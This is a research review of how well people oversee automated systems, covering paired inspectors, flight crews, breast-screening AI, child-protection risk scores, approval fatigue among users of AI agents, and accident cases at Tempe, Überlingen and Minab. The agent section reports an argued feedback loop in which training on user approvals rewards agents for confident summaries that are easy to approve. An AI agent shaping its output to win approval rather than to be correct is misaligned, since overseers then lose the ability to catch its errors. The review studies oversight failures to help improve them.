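Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, replaced the first inspector with a robot arm. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults, again using the mouse to uncover each blurred image. The robot took half an hour to go through all the boards, and the students took about 90 minutes. Some students worked alone, while the others received boards that the robot had supposedly inspected, with red marks around the defects. The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the experiment, then missed five.

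Neither group loafed by the usual measures. Both uncovered about the same area, took about the same time, and said they had tried hard and felt responsible. Yet the students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of the five defects it had missed, while those working alone found 4.2 of the same five. Cymek and colleagues think the robot's partners kept moving the mouse as usual but paid less attention to what it uncovered, which they call "looking but not seeing". This is a plausible guess, as they did not measure attention directly. If it is right, a log showing that a reviewer opened every file and spent the normal time on it would not establish that she was paying attention.

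For the human and robot together, the result looks quite different. The robot had marked 91 of the 96 defects. If the students left its correct marks in place, each team found about 94, or 98%. Students working alone found about 80%. The team was much better than a person alone, but it left 1.7 of the robot's five misses undetected, compared with 0.8 for someone inspecting with the attention of a solo worker. (The robot's performance was staged, so the 98% depends on how reliable the researchers decided to make it.)

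The experiment also can't separate social loafing from automation bias. Students working alone saw no marks, so the marks themselves may have drawn attention away from the rest of the board, regardless of their source. A fairer comparison would include a group that saw the same marks without being told about a robot partner.

### Flight crews and automation bias

Researchers in the United States studied the question in terms of automation bias and distinguished two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automation did not alert them to it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the automation even though other information contradicts it.

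Skitka first measured how much an automated aid contributed to these errors in people working alone. Eighty students flew simulated flights, in which they kept an aircraft symbol on a moving target, reported waypoints on a map and watched gauges. Half had an aid that announced most events. These students missed an average of 2.4 of six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.2 of the same events. The aid still improved performance over all 100 events.

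She then compared 48 two-person crews with 48 students flying alone, all using the aid. On average, participants made 1.9 omission errors and 3.3 commission errors, with six opportunities for each. Having a second crew member made no significant difference to either. In the published article, *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) make the stronger claim that crews and solo performers were equally likely to make both kinds of error.

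This seems to conflict with the Berlin experiments, in which pairs usually found more faults than one person working alone. But in Berlin, a fault counted as found as soon as either partner detected it. Skitka's crews divided the work differently. Only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed a gauge in the red zone helped only if the pilot then responded. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work on. Skitka recorded each crew's errors but not how closely each member watched the instruments, so her results can't show whether the crews loafed, were distracted by their other work, or failed to act on what one of them had seen.

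A parallel simulation at NASA Ames used professional pilots and also found automation bias in crews. No pilots flew alone for comparison, so the study shows that the bias persists with two trained people but not whether the second pilot reduces it.

Training helped a little, reducing commission errors but not omission errors. Students whom Skitka had taught about both kinds of error made 2.6 commission errors, compared with 3.8 among those who had learned only that they could verify the aid's instructions. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. Skitka's results fit this conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since even the best-trained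 group followed more than two of the six wrong instructions.

The evidence on accountability is mixed too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But when Mosier and colleagues later reanalyzed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. This may simply be because careful pilots are more inclined to say they feel accountable.

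Both this result and the Berlin result on individual feedback would make sense, despite their apparent contradiction, if individual evaluation restores the effort that people lose by sharing a task but doesn't make a solo worker more careful. Mosier's pilots flew alone, so they shared responsibility with no one. In Berlin, the prospect of individual feedback brought partners back to the level of someone working alone, but not above it.

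### Groups that receive advice from AI

More recent experiments study groups that discuss an AI system's advice and decide together, rather than two people monitoring in parallel. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups and individuals who both used AI advice to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Groups made fairer decisions by one criterion, accuracy equality, which requires decisions to be equally accurate for different sections of the population. They were also more willing to credit the AI for correct decisions. Neither finding shows that groups catch more of the AI's mistakes.

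*Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (2025) studied real teams that decided cases with the help of an algorithm. Its discussion suggests that working in teams may have contributed to the tool's success. The experiment could not compare teams with individuals directly, so the researchers used day-to-day changes in team size. This evidence is weaker because a team may be smaller on some days for reasons that also affect its decisions, such as a staff shortage.

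In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions, then saw advice from two AI systems and could change their answers. When both systems gave the same correct answer, teams that had been wrong switched to it 82% of the time, compared with 68% on average. When both agreed on a wrong answer, the share of correct teams that abandoned their answer rose above 10%. When one system shared a team's mistake, the team failed to adopt the other system's correct advice 64.5% of the time.

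The teams evidently treated agreement between the systems as a sign that the answer was right. This is reasonable if the systems make mistakes independently, but two AI models with similar training may well make the same mistakes. No one played alone, so the experiment does not show whether discussion made people more or less likely to accept a wrong answer.

### Students, strangers and short sessions

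The Berlin participants were mostly young, new to their task, and paired with someone they did not know. Their sessions lasted 48 to 90 minutes. A trained inspector may work with the same colleague for years and know what he tends to overlook. She might rely on him more selectively than a student who has watched a scripted partner make no mistakes for 45 minutes, or she might have stopped checking his work long ago.

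Participants in a laboratory probably loaf less because they assume that someone is observing them, so Cymek expects that the effects could be larger at work. But workers may also have more reason to be careful than a student who faces no consequences for missing an E. A radiologist who misses a tumour, for example, may harm a patient and her own career. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

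Targets were also far more common than in many real inspections. One image in ten contained an E, whereas breast screening finds about three to five cancers in every 1,000 cases. Cymek notes that people are more likely to miss things they seldom find. A second inspector in breast screening could work for weeks without finding a cancer that her colleague had missed, so she would have little reason to believe her check is useful.

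The samples were also small. Cymek calculated that about 51 participants would be enough to detect large differences between groups, so the absence of significant loafing in her 2024 experiments does not rule out a moderate amount. The averages in the non-blinded experiment suggest that second inspectors spend 8% less time on each image than they would alone, but confirming this would take a much larger experiment.

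The Berlin experiments tested no more than two checkers. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan (2004) in which social loafing lowers individual reliability by about 15% with each person added. Teams of two or three would still be more reliable than one person, but larger teams would eventually become less reliable. Cymek recommends testing for loafing again before adding a third inspector.

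## Observed practice with several reviewers or many approvals

Many breast-screening programmes already have a third check after two people have read the mammogram (breast X-ray). Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) describe the British version in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. Two trained readers each decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Some cases then go to arbitration, where colleagues settle them. Some centres send only the cases on which the readers disagree, while others send every case that either reader wants to recall. Programmes in Sweden and Germany hold a consensus meeting for much the same purpose.

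The readers are professionals who see cancer at the rate it occurs among the women who attend screening. Studying their behaviour can therefore address some of the doubts about experiments in which students search for letters.

### One reader instead of two

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, tested using one radiologist instead of two to read some mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system first gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist then read each examination with a low or intermediate score, and two read each one with a high score. The system also supported the radiologists while they read.

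According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. If workload means the number of readings, nearly nine in ten women in the AI group had one human reader instead of two.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results for 105,915 women. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's final screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept anything below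 1.20. The results make a large increase in missed cancers unlikely, but they do not establish a decrease.

Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. Most of the improvement came from finding about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found in a later round, and some might never have caused symptoms.

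The trial's result is good evidence that a programme with AI doesn't need two human readers for every image. It doesn't show how much the second reader had been contributing, because the trial changed the number of readers and the information they had at the same time. To separate the two effects, the trial would have needed a third group with one reader and no AI.

### Who raised the flag

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, kept both radiologists and added AI as a third reader. The three worked independently, and any of them could send a case to the consensus meeting. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist and the AI together found 261 cancers, while the two radiologists found 250. The ratio was 1.04 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), so the researchers concluded that AI could replace one of the radiologists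 without reducing detection.

In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues sorted the flagged examinations of 54,991 women by who had flagged them. The design also let them compare how the meeting responded to flags from people and from AI.

| Who flagged the examination | Examinations | Women recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
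| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| Two radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

The meeting recalled women flagged by only one radiologist three times as often as women flagged only by the AI, but the women recalled after an AI flag were over six times as likely to have cancer. When two radiologists flagged a woman and the AI did not, the meeting recalled 40 women for every cancer, compared with four when one radiologist and the AI both flagged her. Two radiologists with similar training may well raise the same false alarms, in which case the second radiologist's flag is weaker evidence of cancer than it seems.

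The 3.4% covers only cases that the AI had analysed and not flagged, which is already evidence against cancer, so it doesn't establish that the meeting was prejudiced against the AI. Among all cases that at least one human flagged, including those the AI also flagged, the meeting recalled 35%, and 17% of the women recalled had cancer. That isn't far from the 22%, which is based on only 19 cancers among 86 women, so the difference could easily be chance.

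*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske et al., 2026) reports a similar study of 15,356 women in Germany. Two readers and a programme director met to discuss every flagged case and could see the AI's results. They recalled 17% of the cases flagged only by the AI and 49% of those flagged by a human reader. The AI-only figures here are calculated by subtracting the published totals for double reading from those for all three readers. The German reviewers were also more reluctant to act on the AI alone, but in this study the reluctance looks reasonable, because 7% of the women recalled in the AI-only group had cancer, compared with 15% in the other group.

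In Aberdeen, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, tried a version in which staff did not see the AI's opinion until they had finished. All 10,889 women had routine double reading, which found 106 cancers. If the AI suggested a recall and the routine process had not led to one, two or three people reviewed the case again. (This group includes some cases that had already gone to arbitration.)

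| Study | AI-only flags | Women recalled | Cancers among those recalled | Cancers per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dembrower and colleagues | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) | 1.0 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 (7%) | 1.2 |
| de Vries and colleagues | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 (20%) | 0.8 |

The German meeting recalled about four times the share of AI-only cases that the other two did, yet all three found roughly one cancer per hundred flags. The comparison is rough because the studies used different software, thresholds and populations and found few cancers, but it gives no sign that the stricter meetings missed many cancers.

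Four of the 11 extra cancers in Aberdeen had gone to arbitration before the AI-assisted review. People had discussed those images and decided against a recall, but the AI's flag led to a different decision on the same evidence. A further review can therefore be useful even after several people have looked, if something new prompts it.

In the Aberdeen study, staff spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the extra reviews, whereas a routine reading takes about a minute. A review can be short because the case was easy or because the reviewer was inattentive, and the times alone do not show which. More than half of the dismissals were because the area had not notably changed since an earlier mammogram, which an experienced reader can probably see in seconds. The short reviews also led to seven recalls and the detection of three cancers.

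The images of 4,992 women never reached the AI for the additional check because old software ended the session after 30 minutes of inactivity. All of these women still had the routine human readings, but describing the programme as "two readers plus AI" would have been false for 29% of its patients.

### Cancers among the dismissed cases

In ScreenTrustCAD, the 1,800 women whom only the AI flagged and the meeting did not recall had no further tests, so the proportion of recalled women with cancer is not direct evidence of how many of these 1,800 had cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the investigators planned to count interval cancers among them once enough time had passed.

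Warren and colleagues used old mammograms from two London centres with 39 months of follow-up, so they already knew which women had later developed cancer. They compared the original two human readers with the first reader plus an AI system, and asked 22 readers, working in pairs, to arbitrate the 8,732 resulting cases.

The arbitration meeting removed most of the human and AI pair's advantage over two human readers. Before arbitration, the pair with AI had flagged 32% of interval cancers and 34% of the cancers that screening found three years later, compared with 15% and 13% for the two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were about 9% and 8% with AI, and 6% for both kinds of cancer without it.

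In total, the arbiters overruled the AI's suggestion to recall 93 women who had cancer or later developed it, and 2,307 of the 3,124 women it had wrongly suggested recalling. These decisions were right about 25 times as often as they were wrong, although a missed cancer matters far more than an unnecessary recall.

Some of the 93 cases were hardly mistakes. Experts had recorded the cancer's location in 84 of them, and in 36 of those the AI had marked only other places. An arbiter who dismisses a harmless spot has judged it correctly, even if the woman has a tumour elsewhere. The meeting failed most clearly in the 24 cases where the AI marked only the cancer.

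The arbiters could see which opinion was the AI's, so Warren and colleagues cannot tell whether the arbiters distrusted the source of these flags or doubted the findings themselves. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* provides a little evidence. In that study, second readers dismissed 13 cancers that an AI first reader had correctly flagged, seven when the study disclosed the source of the first opinion and six when it concealed it. If the two conditions were about equally common, disclosure made little difference, but 13 cases are too few to be sure.

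Replacing a reader with AI also moved work from one decision point to another. The share of women whose cases needed arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4% at one London centre and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the other. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time would still fall by an estimated 36% and 44%, respectively. A larger British study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, reported a 60% increase in arbitration readings. According to the study, some services let radiographers read screening images but not arbitrate, so the extra work may not go to the people whose time is saved.

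### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Child-protection workers make a similar decision with less information, and no later test, such as a biopsy, shows whether they were right. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline call workers decide whether a report of abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied what happened after the county began giving call workers a risk score from 1 to 20 in August 2016.

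For every child in a report, the software predicts the risk that the authorities will place the child outside the home and the risk that somebody will report the child again. The worker sees the highest of these scores. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the case also gets the label "mandatory screen-in", but the worker can still close the case if a supervisor approves.

A worker can therefore open an investigation alone, but closing a high-scoring case takes two people. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, the decision to close these cases goes through a hierarchy. This gives the family less protection against an unnecessary investigation and a child at risk more protection against the agency failing to act.

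After the launch, the county discovered that the software had been calculating some of its inputs wrongly. For example, database queries returned zero when the records contained other values. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones that workers had seen. Most were the same or very close, but some were not. The fault had created a test in which workers saw wrong scores for real families, which ethics boards would probably not have approved as a planned experiment.

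A wrong score could change how many people took part in a decision. If the software calculated a child's placement score as 19 when it should have been 12, the worker would have needed a supervisor's approval to close the case. If it calculated 12 when the score should have been 19, she could have closed the case alone.

The tool clearly affected the staff's decisions, which changed after it was introduced. But staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it meant going to a supervisor. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people in this role can catch some of the tool's errors and that full automation would be risky.

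Skitka's students, by contrast, followed more than half of the wrong instructions they received. One likely reason for the difference is that the call workers knew what the caller had said and could open the administrative records from which the software calculated the score. A worker who saw several earlier reports in the file had grounds to doubt a low score, even if she did not know about the fault.

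They might also have been sceptical of the tool in general, but that would not explain the result, because it would lower agreement with right and wrong scores alike. De-Arteaga and colleagues discuss algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, which researchers have found mostly in forecasting tasks.

The evidence has other limits. A "wrong" score here is one that differs from the score the software should have shown, and even a correctly calculated score can misjudge a family. The errors were also not random but affected families with particular kinds of records, whom staff might have treated differently anyway. The record of a closed high-scoring case shows that a worker and a supervisor agreed, but not what either would have done alone. The study therefore supports having people in this process, but it does not show that two people are better than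 one.

In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that the same tool would have made more racially unequal decisions on its own than the workers made with it. The finding held in updated data from the county. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that introducing the tool neither widened nor narrowed disparities significantly. The two results are compatible, because the first compares workers using the tool with the tool alone, and the second compares decisions before and after the tool was introduced. The tool never made decisions alone, so the first comparison relies on assumptions about how it would have done so.

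### Teams with and without the score

Allegheny County had no comparison group of similar families whose cases staff handled without the score during the same months. Grimon and Mills had one in *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, the randomised trial of an algorithm for child-protection teams in another American county. The trial randomly assigned 4,681 reports to be reviewed with or without access to a score from 1 to 20.

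About five social workers, including at least one supervisor, discussed each report. Typically, one looked up information while another typed notes into a shared document. They then decided together whether to send an investigator, and sent one in about 30% of cases. Teams with access to the score could choose whether to consult it, and did so in at least 73% of their decisions.

Children whose team had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Teams with the score investigated more of the children who were at risk of harm and fewer of those in better health. They did not carry out more investigations overall or simply investigate the families with the highest scores. From the teams' notes, Grimon and Mills infer that the score drew attention to information it did not contain, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances. The gains were concentrated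 in complicated cases, including those where the workers had written that they were unsure.

The result is stronger than Allegheny's because hospital records measure harm independently of what the agency decided. If the researchers had counted only confirmed abuse, they would have found more of it wherever the teams sent more investigators.

The trial had no individuals to compare with the teams. It also had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that was neither legal nor practical. Grimon and Mills estimate that people with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but this estimate depends on modelling. The findings on race are also tentative, because only 4% of the children were Black.

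### One user with forty approvals

The user of an AI agent must approve the steps of a task that she assigned and wants finished. A radiologist, by contrast, did not ask for the mammogram she reads and gains nothing if it is clear.

Mitchell and colleagues focus on the user who is also the overseer. An agent reorganising a company's files might ask whether it may delete a folder. To answer properly, the user has to know what the folder is for, remember the agent's plan, know what it has already moved, and foresee what else might depend on the folder. The relevant details may be scattered through a long and rapidly changing record of the agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues write that, in practice, users approve one prompt after another to keep the agent going and stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue.

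Their paper argues a position and gives no figures for how often users approve, interrupt or delegate. Its evidence comes from developers' accounts of their own work, research on older kinds of automation and early studies of AI users. In one study it cites, experienced developers who supervised coding agents assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save a lot of time, but they fail in the cases where oversight matters, when the agent departs from its plan or the tests do not cover the fault.

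Approval rates would be hard to interpret even if every company published them. If an agent asks for forty approvals and one of the steps is harmful, a perfectly careful user approves 97.5% of the requests, while a user who clicks without reading approves 100%. Their logs differ by one click, although only the careful user prevented the harm. Interruptions are just as ambiguous, because a user may interrupt an agent after noticing a mistake or after changing her mind about the task.

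Mitchell and colleagues suggest better measures. An organisation can check whether users spend less time on each review while their approval rate stays the same, or whether they fail to slow down when the agent's work becomes more complex. It can also plant known errors and count how many the user catches. Planted errors are more informative than review times, since a quick review may have been an easy one. But they acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behaviour to score well. A user who learns to recognise planted errors might catch all of them and still miss the real ones.

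Forty approvals by one user can give less protection than forty independent checks. Suppose the agent has misunderstood the task, and this is visible at five of its steps. If five people independently review one step each, and each has a 30% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If one user reviews all five, decides at the first that the agent is on the right track, and reads the other four with that assumption, the chance may stay close to 30%. More prompts would then add work but little protection.

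The paper's broader claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". It extends Bainbridge's irony from plant operators to people who use agents every day and so get less practice at the work they are supposed to judge. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that users will adapt, as they did to search engines, by pointing out that a person only has to evaluate a search result but authorises an agent to act. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. A study would settle the question if it followed the same users for months and tested how many errors they catch with and without regular use of an agent.

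Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they do not show that it has happened. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and use them in training, a tired user who accepts a confident summary rewards the agent for producing confident summaries. The next version may be easier to approve without being any safer. Breast screening has some protection against this because biopsies and interval cancers show whether the readers were right, but there is often no such outcome to check a user's approval against.

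Several of their remedies involve other people. They recommend that organisations spread long tasks over shifts, add a second reviewer for consequential actions, and choose overseers who do not benefit from the output they approve. The last recommendation, taken literally, rules out ordinary users, who benefit from nearly everything they approve. It would be realistic in a hospital or a bank, but not for someone who asks an agent to book a holiday.

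They also recommend deciding in advance what an agent may do without asking, so that it asks only when a decision needs human judgement. The MASAI trial similarly assigned one radiologist to most examinations and two to those with high scores. The researchers could check the result by counting the cancers that appeared afterwards. For a comparable check, a company that lets its agents ask less often would need to count the harmful steps that nobody stopped, including those for which the agent never requested approval.

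## Accident reports where several people could have intervened

When people die because nobody stopped a harmful step, official investigators usually try to find out who could have stopped it. They work back from the outcome through decisions made seconds, months or years earlier, often in different organisations.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car drove itself unless the operator in the driver's seat intervened, so strictly speaking she was on the loop, not in it. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's recordings.

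| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown, motionless object |
| 4.2 | It reclassifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | It switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
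| 2.6 | It reclassifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It reclassifies her as an unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and a one-second pause begins |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The pause ends, an alert sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

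She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software discarded an object's earlier positions each time it reclassified the object. It therefore kept treating the woman as motionless, or as traffic in the next lane, while she walked towards the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time that the car was moving looking down. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A rough calculation supports this. The car was 350 feet away when radar first detected the woman. At 44 mph it covered about 65 feet per second, and it could stop in about 70 feet with the braking that police thought possible on that road. An operator who saw her at that moment and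 took two seconds to react would have needed about 200 feet to stop.

### What others had decided before the drive

Other people's decisions had already limited what the operator and the car could do in those seconds.

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so they programmed the one-second pause to let the software check the hazard or the operator take over. No alert sounded when the pause began. After the pause, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could prevent the collision entirely. The engineers also capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³, so the car needed 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, so even without the pause the car could not have reached maximum braking before impact.

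The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic brakes, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its own system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

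Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one ready to take over and one noting events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB thought this removed a safeguard. A second person would probably have noticed that her colleague was watching television, even though she would have spent part of the time looking at a laptop and, as the Berlin experiments suggest, two people may each watch less carefully than one person alone.

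A camera recorded the operator on every trip, but managers rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones, and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had watched this operator's recordings before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Uber had no dedicated safety manager, and Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving automated-vehicle tests.

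### Causes and charges

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system while she was distracted by her phone. It listed three contributing failures at Uber: poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, in which people stop watching a system that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Arizona's weak oversight also contributed, as did the pedestrian's decision to cross there, when drugs may have impaired her judgement. The agency does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil actions for damages.

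Prosecutors charged only the operator. In March 2019, an Arizona county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Although she could brake the car herself, she is a common example of a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over.

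### Überlingen, 2002

The person serving as the last safeguard in Tempe was not watching, but both crews in the mid-air collision near Überlingen, in southern Germany, knew about the danger and were trying to avoid it.

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 passenger plane collided after both had been flying at 36,000 feet under air traffic control from Zurich. All 71 people on board died. One controller was working while his colleague rested. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, found that managers had tolerated this arrangement for years on quiet nights. Its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) lists this tolerance among the systemic causes of the accident.

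Both planes also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of air traffic controllers. It first warns pilots about nearby traffic. If the danger increases, the units on the two planes coordinate to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | No instruction | The controller tells the crew to descend |
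| 36 | TCAS tells the crew to descend, and they begin two seconds later | TCAS tells the crew to climb, but they continue to descend |
| 29 | No new instruction | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 22 | TCAS tells the crew to descend faster | No new instruction |
| 13 | The crew tell the controller about their TCAS descent | No new instruction |
| 8 | No new instruction | TCAS tells the crew to climb faster |

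The Boeing crew received instructions only from TCAS, all of them to descend, while the Tupolev crew had to choose between the controller's instructions and those from TCAS.

Five people were in the Tupolev's cockpit, and at least one noticed that TCAS and the controller were giving opposite instructions. About half a minute before the collision, a pilot in a rear seat pointed out that TCAS said "climb". A pilot in front answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the pilot in the rear seat asked, "Descend?" The controller had no display of the TCAS instructions, so he did not know that he was contradicting one when he repeated his own.

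The planes collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. They would probably have stayed apart if both crews had given priority to the same source. If both had followed TCAS, the Boeing would have descended and the Tupolev would have climbed. If both had put the controller first, the Tupolev would have descended while the Boeing stayed at 36,000 feet, because the controller had not told the Boeing to move. They collided at 34,890 feet, so the Tupolev would have passed roughly 1,100 feet below the Boeing.

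Eight people were directly involved, seven in the two cockpits and one controller. A second controller might have noticed the conflict earlier, before TCAS had to intervene. But once the crew had contradictory instructions, another person could have helped only by settling which one to obey. The BFU found that the rules on this from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory. In 2003, ICAO made it explicit that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do something else.

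News coverage of the report differed on who was responsible. Swissinfo's headline, *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots*, names the controller who gave the last instruction and the pilots who followed it. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* describes Skyguide, the controller's employer, as the most widely criticised party. The BFU itself says its purpose is not to assign blame.

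### Minab, 2026

The Pentagon has not published an official account of how people approved the US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. It began an investigation in March, but by mid-October senior officials intended to withhold the report until after the November midterms and had not settled on a date, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Bloomberg's account, also published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), is based on interviews with anonymous officials involved in the investigation. The evidence is therefore much weaker than for Tempe or Überlingen, where investigators published recordings and their reasoning.

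The officials described an accumulation of small decisions rather than a single catastrophic one. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound. By 2017 walls separated the two, and a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a system that was not linked to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the entry went into Maven, Palantir software that combines military data and helps staff select targets.

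Traditionally, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews all handle a target, and each could in principle object. But if they all relied on the same database entry, they were likely to share its mistake. They also had little time. The US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes.

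Some staff at Central Command, which carried out the strike, expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir says that finding flaws in the intelligence is not its responsibility and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Central Command had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site. Such a review was routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the mistake.

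CNN's sources gave a different emphasis. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, they said that the targeting systems had marked some records as outdated and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway, partly for speed. US officials neither confirmed nor denied this. Both accounts could be true, because a general warning that a record is old differs from a note that the site has changed. But they point to different remedies. Connecting the analyst's system to the database would help staff who never saw the note, but it might not stop commanders from disregarding a warning they had seen.

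The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* repeats a New York Times finding that targeting officials relied on satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the other evidence, because the school's walls and pitch were already there in 2019, seven years before the strike. Either the images were older than reported, or somebody looked at them and did not recognise a school.

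The death toll and the strike's legality are also in dispute. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children, while Straight Arrow News gives Iranian state media's figure of at least 168 children and 14 teachers. The US has not publicly accepted responsibility. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, the Trump administration first tried to attribute the strike to Iran, but weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not have. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The finding is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, and the White House dismissed it.

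### Single cases and hindsight

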